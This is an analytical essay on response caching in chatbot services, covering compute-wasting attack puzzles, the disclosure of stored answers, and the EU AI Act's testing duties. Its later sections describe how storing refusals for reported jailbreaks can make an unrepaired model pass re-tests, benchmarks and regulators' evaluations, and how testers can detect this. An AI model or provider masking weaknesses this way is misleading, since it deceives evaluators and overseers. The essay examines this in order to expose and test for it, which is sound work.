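Attack prompts harm other users more when the service is busy. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, they halved throughput for honest users on a server with a single queue. On a service with idle machines, the same prompts would cost the provider money without delaying anyone. Cost alone is a weaker reason than delay to treat a request differently, because honest users also send text that is expensive to process. Liu and colleagues cite a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that politeness and wordiness from users cost the company "tens of millions of dollars", but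 few people would conclude that OpenAI may give polite users worse answers.

A provider may reasonably protect shared capacity, but this doesn't justify every measure. If two measures save about the same computation, the provider should choose the one that burdens honest users less, such as a correct stored answer instead of a block.

The weakest premise is that a stored answer serves the user as well as a fresh one. Sometimes it serves the user better. When DeepSeek's chatbot gave a nonsense reply to a word puzzle, a checked stored answer would have told the user immediately that the puzzle has no solution. But the premise fails when the stored answer is wrong or belongs to a slightly different puzzle.

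A cached answer can also mislead users when it is right. Some people ask a question twice to check whether the model gives the same answer. If a model answers a puzzle correctly 70 percent of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, two independent replies will both be right 49 percent of the time and will give the same wrong answer 0.9 percent of the time. Matching replies are therefore right about 98 percent of the time. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the true gain is smaller. A cache returns the same stored answer both times, so a user who takes the two copies for separate attempts will trust the answer more without having learned anything.

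Other people ask in order to learn about the model. A tester, or a company deciding which model to buy, needs to see what the model would have written, including its errors, so even a perfect stored answer is useless to them. The provider usually can't tell from a prompt which kind of person sent it. The argument therefore supports stored answers only if users can also get a fresh reply, and they will only ask for one if they know the first reply was stored.

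### The argument from deception

A provider should tell users when an answer comes from a cache. Someone who sends a chatbot a puzzle believes that the model is working on it. If the answer is cached, that belief is false, and the difference may matter to the user, for example when comparing two replies.

Many users probably have no opinion about how a chatbot produces its answers, and a provider doesn't deceive them just by staying silent. But a service's design can lead users to believe that each answer is newly generated. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, displays the model's thinking time above each answer. If a provider displayed an invented thinking time above a stored answer, it would be making a false statement. Gu and colleagues suggested hiding caching from attackers by delaying stored answers so that they look newly generated, which comes close to making a false statement too.

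One reply is that web services cache all the time, which is a good comparison for an exact cache, where the stored answer was written for the same request. A news site sends most of its readers a saved copy of an article, and nobody feels deceived. But a semantic cache may return an answer to somebody else's question, as if the news site sometimes sent readers a different article on a similar subject.

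The comparison with web caching also fails when people pay for the work of generating a response or want to examine that work. An engineer who measures how quickly a site builds its pages has to bypass the cache. Web standards allow this by letting a server report a copy's age and a browser request a fresh copy. To that extent, web standards support disclosure.

A provider could add a note to the reply: "This is a prepared answer to a similar question. You can ask for a new attempt." Attackers would learn from the note that the provider knows the puzzle, but they can already tell that from the speed of the reply. A sentence in the terms of service would reveal less, but it would not help a user decide whether to trust a particular reply.

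### The names ChatGPT would not say

In late 2024, ChatGPT users ran into a fixed rule that nobody had explained to them. When they asked who David Mayer was, the chatbot stopped partway through its reply, erased the text and showed an error message, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

OpenAI first said ChatGPT may withhold information about some people to protect their privacy. It later said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and corrected the error. Several other names still stopped the chatbot, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024). One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had taken legal action after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been arrested for bribery. Another was Jonathan Turley, a law professor. The chatbot had said he was accused of sexual harassment, but the accusations seem never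 to have existed. Turley criticised OpenAI's "lack of response and transparency".

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor whose name also caused the error, said he had not asked for this and did not know why it happened. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), which he directs, quotes him comparing the message to the Windows "blue screen of death". The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* noted that OpenAI had quietly fixed the error for the first name but had not explained the others.

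When the New York Times asked the chatbot about the problem after the fix, it replied that it wasn't sure what had happened and that it could normally mention any name. A model can't reliably report on the filters around it, so asking the model whether it wrote a reply won't tell users if the reply was a stored answer.

OpenAI has not said how the rule worked, and nothing suggests that it involved a response cache. The incident is still relevant because people could see the failure. They compared notes about an error message, but they would have much less reason to investigate a stored answer that reads like any other. OpenAI may have had good reasons not to discuss individuals, particularly where there were legal disputes, but it could still have said that a filter had ended the reply without explaining why the name was on a list.

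### A student whose puzzle looks like an attack

A student who asks for help with a timetable exercise may match a stored attack prompt. A better detector can't entirely solve this. Liu and colleagues give a lower limit on the error rate of any detector that has to tell attacks from honest use. If half of the cases are attacks, the detector is wrong in at least a share

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-e^{-\Delta}}}{2}$$

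of them. Here $\Delta$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the prompts and replies in attacks differ statistically from those in honest use. If they don't differ at all, $\Delta$ is zero and the detector can do no better than guess. At $\Delta$ = 0.1 it is wrong at least 35 percent of the time, and at $\Delta$ = 1 at least 10 percent. The value depends on which honest users one compares with the attackers. It will be smaller for students who send logic puzzles than for people who want recipes.

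A match with a stored prompt is therefore evidence that a request may need a lot of computation, but it is weak evidence of why someone sent it. The provider should not warn the student or suspend her account because of a single match, though thousands of matches from one account in an hour could justify doing so.

A user is also owed an answer to her own question. The provider can help her notice a false match by stating which question the stored answer addresses, such as "for five guests at a round table". If she has six guests, she can see the mistake and ask for a new answer. A short restatement is safer than showing the stored prompt, which might still work as an attack on another company's model.

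Even when the match is correct, an answer alone may be no use to a student who has to hand in her working. For puzzles that students are likely to send, the provider should store an explanation with the answer. This takes little work, because the provider writes each explanation only once.

### A customer who pays by the token

A developer who pays by the token may welcome a stored answer, depending on how the provider charges for it. At the GPT-5.5 Pro price given earlier, a long reply to an attack puzzle costs about $5. A stored answer of 50 tokens costs just over one cent if the provider charges only for the text it returns. If the provider charged for the reasoning a fresh reply would have needed, the customer would pay about $5 for computation the provider did not run for that request.

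The provider did do some work in advance. Three test runs on an attack puzzle would cost roughly $15 at the same price. If the answer is used 1,000 times, a surcharge of 1.5 cents per use covers that cost. Such a charge is acceptable if the provider announces it and lists it separately from generated tokens. Providers that already report key-value cache use could list stored answers in the same record.

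The provider also has less reason to use a stored answer here, because the customer pays for long replies and the only remaining justification is a shortage of machines. The customer has chosen a particular model and may have specified the format or language of the reply, and an answer prepared for someone else might not follow those instructions. Stored answers should therefore be off by default for these customers, who could turn them on to save money.

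If the customer runs a tutoring service, its students also need to know about stored answers. The service can't tell them unless the provider marks each reply.

### A tester who checks whether a weakness is gone

Suppose a tester reports 100 working jailbreaks to two providers. One trains its model to resist them, while the other leaves its model unchanged and stores a refusal for each prompt. A month later the tester resends the prompts, and both services refuse. The table gives invented results for this test and several others.

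| Test | Successes where the provider repaired the model | Successes where the provider stored replies |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 reported prompts | 2 | 0 |
| The reported prompts, later in a conversation | 4 | 75 |
| 100 new prompts from the same attack families | 10 | 80 |
| The reported prompts, sent directly to the model | 2 | 95 |

The provider that did not change its model scores better on the old test, and the tester could not discover this by repeating the test.

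A tester can quickly tell the two cases apart with new prompts. Suppose these prompts succeed 10 percent of the time against the repaired model and 80 percent of the time against the one that relies on stored replies. A tester who tries ten and takes five or more successes as a sign of stored replies will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time in either case. This assumes that the attempts are independent. Rewordings of a single prompt may succeed or fail together, so the tester should base the prompts on several different ideas.

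A cache with a loose threshold may also match the new prompts. To check for this, the tester can send requests that are close to the reported ones but call for a different response. For a jailbreak, this could be a harmless question in nearly the same words, which a repaired model should answer but a loose cache will refuse. For a puzzle, the tester can change one condition so that the solution is different. If the cache still matches the altered puzzle, it will return the old solution.

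Speed and wording are weaker evidence that a reply was stored. A stored reply arrives quickly and is the same every time, but a model can also refuse quickly, and one that runs without randomness will tend to repeat itself. The provider could also keep several versions of each stored reply, so varied wording doesn't rule out storage.

The clearest test is to send the prompts to the model without the systems around it. Ahmad and colleagues compare several levels of access that OpenAI has considered for outside testers, from early models without safeguards to the finished product. They note that only the finished product fully represents the protection in use. But a tester who sees only the finished product can't tell whether the model or another layer stopped an attack. Access to the same model with the store of known attack prompts switched off would settle the question. If the provider won't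 allow this, an independent tester could watch it run the comparison. Ahmad and colleagues value outside testers partly because such testers reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest.

Stored replies can also mislead the provider's own staff. If a response cache answers the prompts in the provider's automated safety tests, every later version of the model will pass, however weak it is. The provider should therefore run these tests with the cache switched off.

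Storing a refusal can still be a sensible first response, because it protects users within minutes, while retraining a model takes much longer. Majumdar and colleagues expect an organisation to know what can go wrong, but not to deal with every risk that a red team finds. A provider that leaves the model unrepaired should record the weakness as open and not tell the tester that it is fixed.

An honest report to the tester might read: "We now return a prepared refusal to the prompts you sent. The model has not changed, and most new prompts of this type still work." The provider should also name the model version and give results on held-out attacks with the store on and off. It can keep the report confidential until it has repaired the model, because attackers could use the report to find prompts that still work.

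A provider that has made a real fix should supply the same figures. Google's replay of old injections showed that a good score on old prompts is weak evidence even when the provider has trained the model.

### A benchmark with items near stored prompts

Some of the honest mathematics problems that a provider saves along with attacks may closely resemble questions in a published benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 200 puzzles, and the model alone solves 120 of them, or 60 percent. The cache matches 30 puzzles and returns stored answers for them. The model would have solved 18 of those 30. If all 30 stored answers are right, the score rises to 132, or 66 percent. If 20 of the stored answers belong to slightly different puzzles and are wrong, the score falls to 112, or 56 percent.

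The model will also look cheaper to run. If each puzzle normally takes 12,000 tokens and a match takes almost none, the average falls to 10,200. A buyer comparing models by cost per puzzle would expect savings that disappear on new puzzles.

The same problem arises when benchmark questions leak into a model's training data, but that effect is difficult to remove. With a cache, the provider can switch it off for evaluators or mark stored replies so that evaluators can exclude them. The provider might object that the cache is part of the public service and that a benchmark should measure what users get. That is reasonable if the published result describes the whole service, but the score is misleading in a comparison of models, especially if the other providers switched their caches off.

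Evaluators can protect themselves by writing a second version of each question with a different answer. A large gap between the scores on the two versions would be a warning that the system was using cached responses or that the model had memorised the original questions in training, but it would not show which.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", to identify and reduce systemic risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). These are highly capable models that could do large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The testing duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must also assess and reduce these risks and report incidents to the AI Office, the part of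 the European Commission that supervises such models (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may evaluate a model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge whether the provider complies if the information it has gathered is not enough. Before it requests access, it may question the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

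The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for access. The Commission can request access to a programming interface, the source code, the model's parameters or the machines that host the model, and permission to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can request as much access as the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and the Commission can require it to turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

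Public accounts describe these powers in more detail than their use. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. In one set of requests, the Office asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The requests require documents and explanations, and the Office can test a model if the replies are insufficient.

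On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported a few days later that the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

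### What the law might imply for stored answers

Neither the duty to test nor the rules on access mention response caches. The points below are inferences from their wording, and the Commission or a court could interpret it differently.

The duty covers adversarial testing "of the model". If a cache answers a test prompt, the prompt never reaches the model, so the result could hardly count as a test of it, though the cache might still count as one of the provider's safeguards. This matters mainly for jailbreaks, because a puzzle that slows down a chatbot probably falls outside the risks that the Commission wants providers to address. Those risks include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyber offence, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

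A cache that intercepted the Commission's own test prompts could count as a constraint that impedes the evaluation, and the provider would then have to switch it off. The Commission's power over logging would also help, because a provider that can't record the evaluators' prompts can't store replies to them before a second round of tests.

Providers also need to be careful when they describe a fix to the AI Office. Requests for information must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies, according to Mondaq. A provider might be giving misleading information if it wrote that it had repaired the model when it had only stored responses to the reported prompts.

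Ordinary users get less from the Act. Since August 2026, providers have had to tell chatbot users that they are dealing with an automated system. A provider can satisfy that duty without saying which replies came from a cache.

The Act's complaint channels also leave a gap for outside testers. Help Net Security reports that the public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build on someone else's model, such as the tutoring service, can report suspected breaches of those duties through a separate channel, and an engineer at the provider could report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. None of the three channels is designed for an independent tester who suspects that a supposed repair is only a stored reply.
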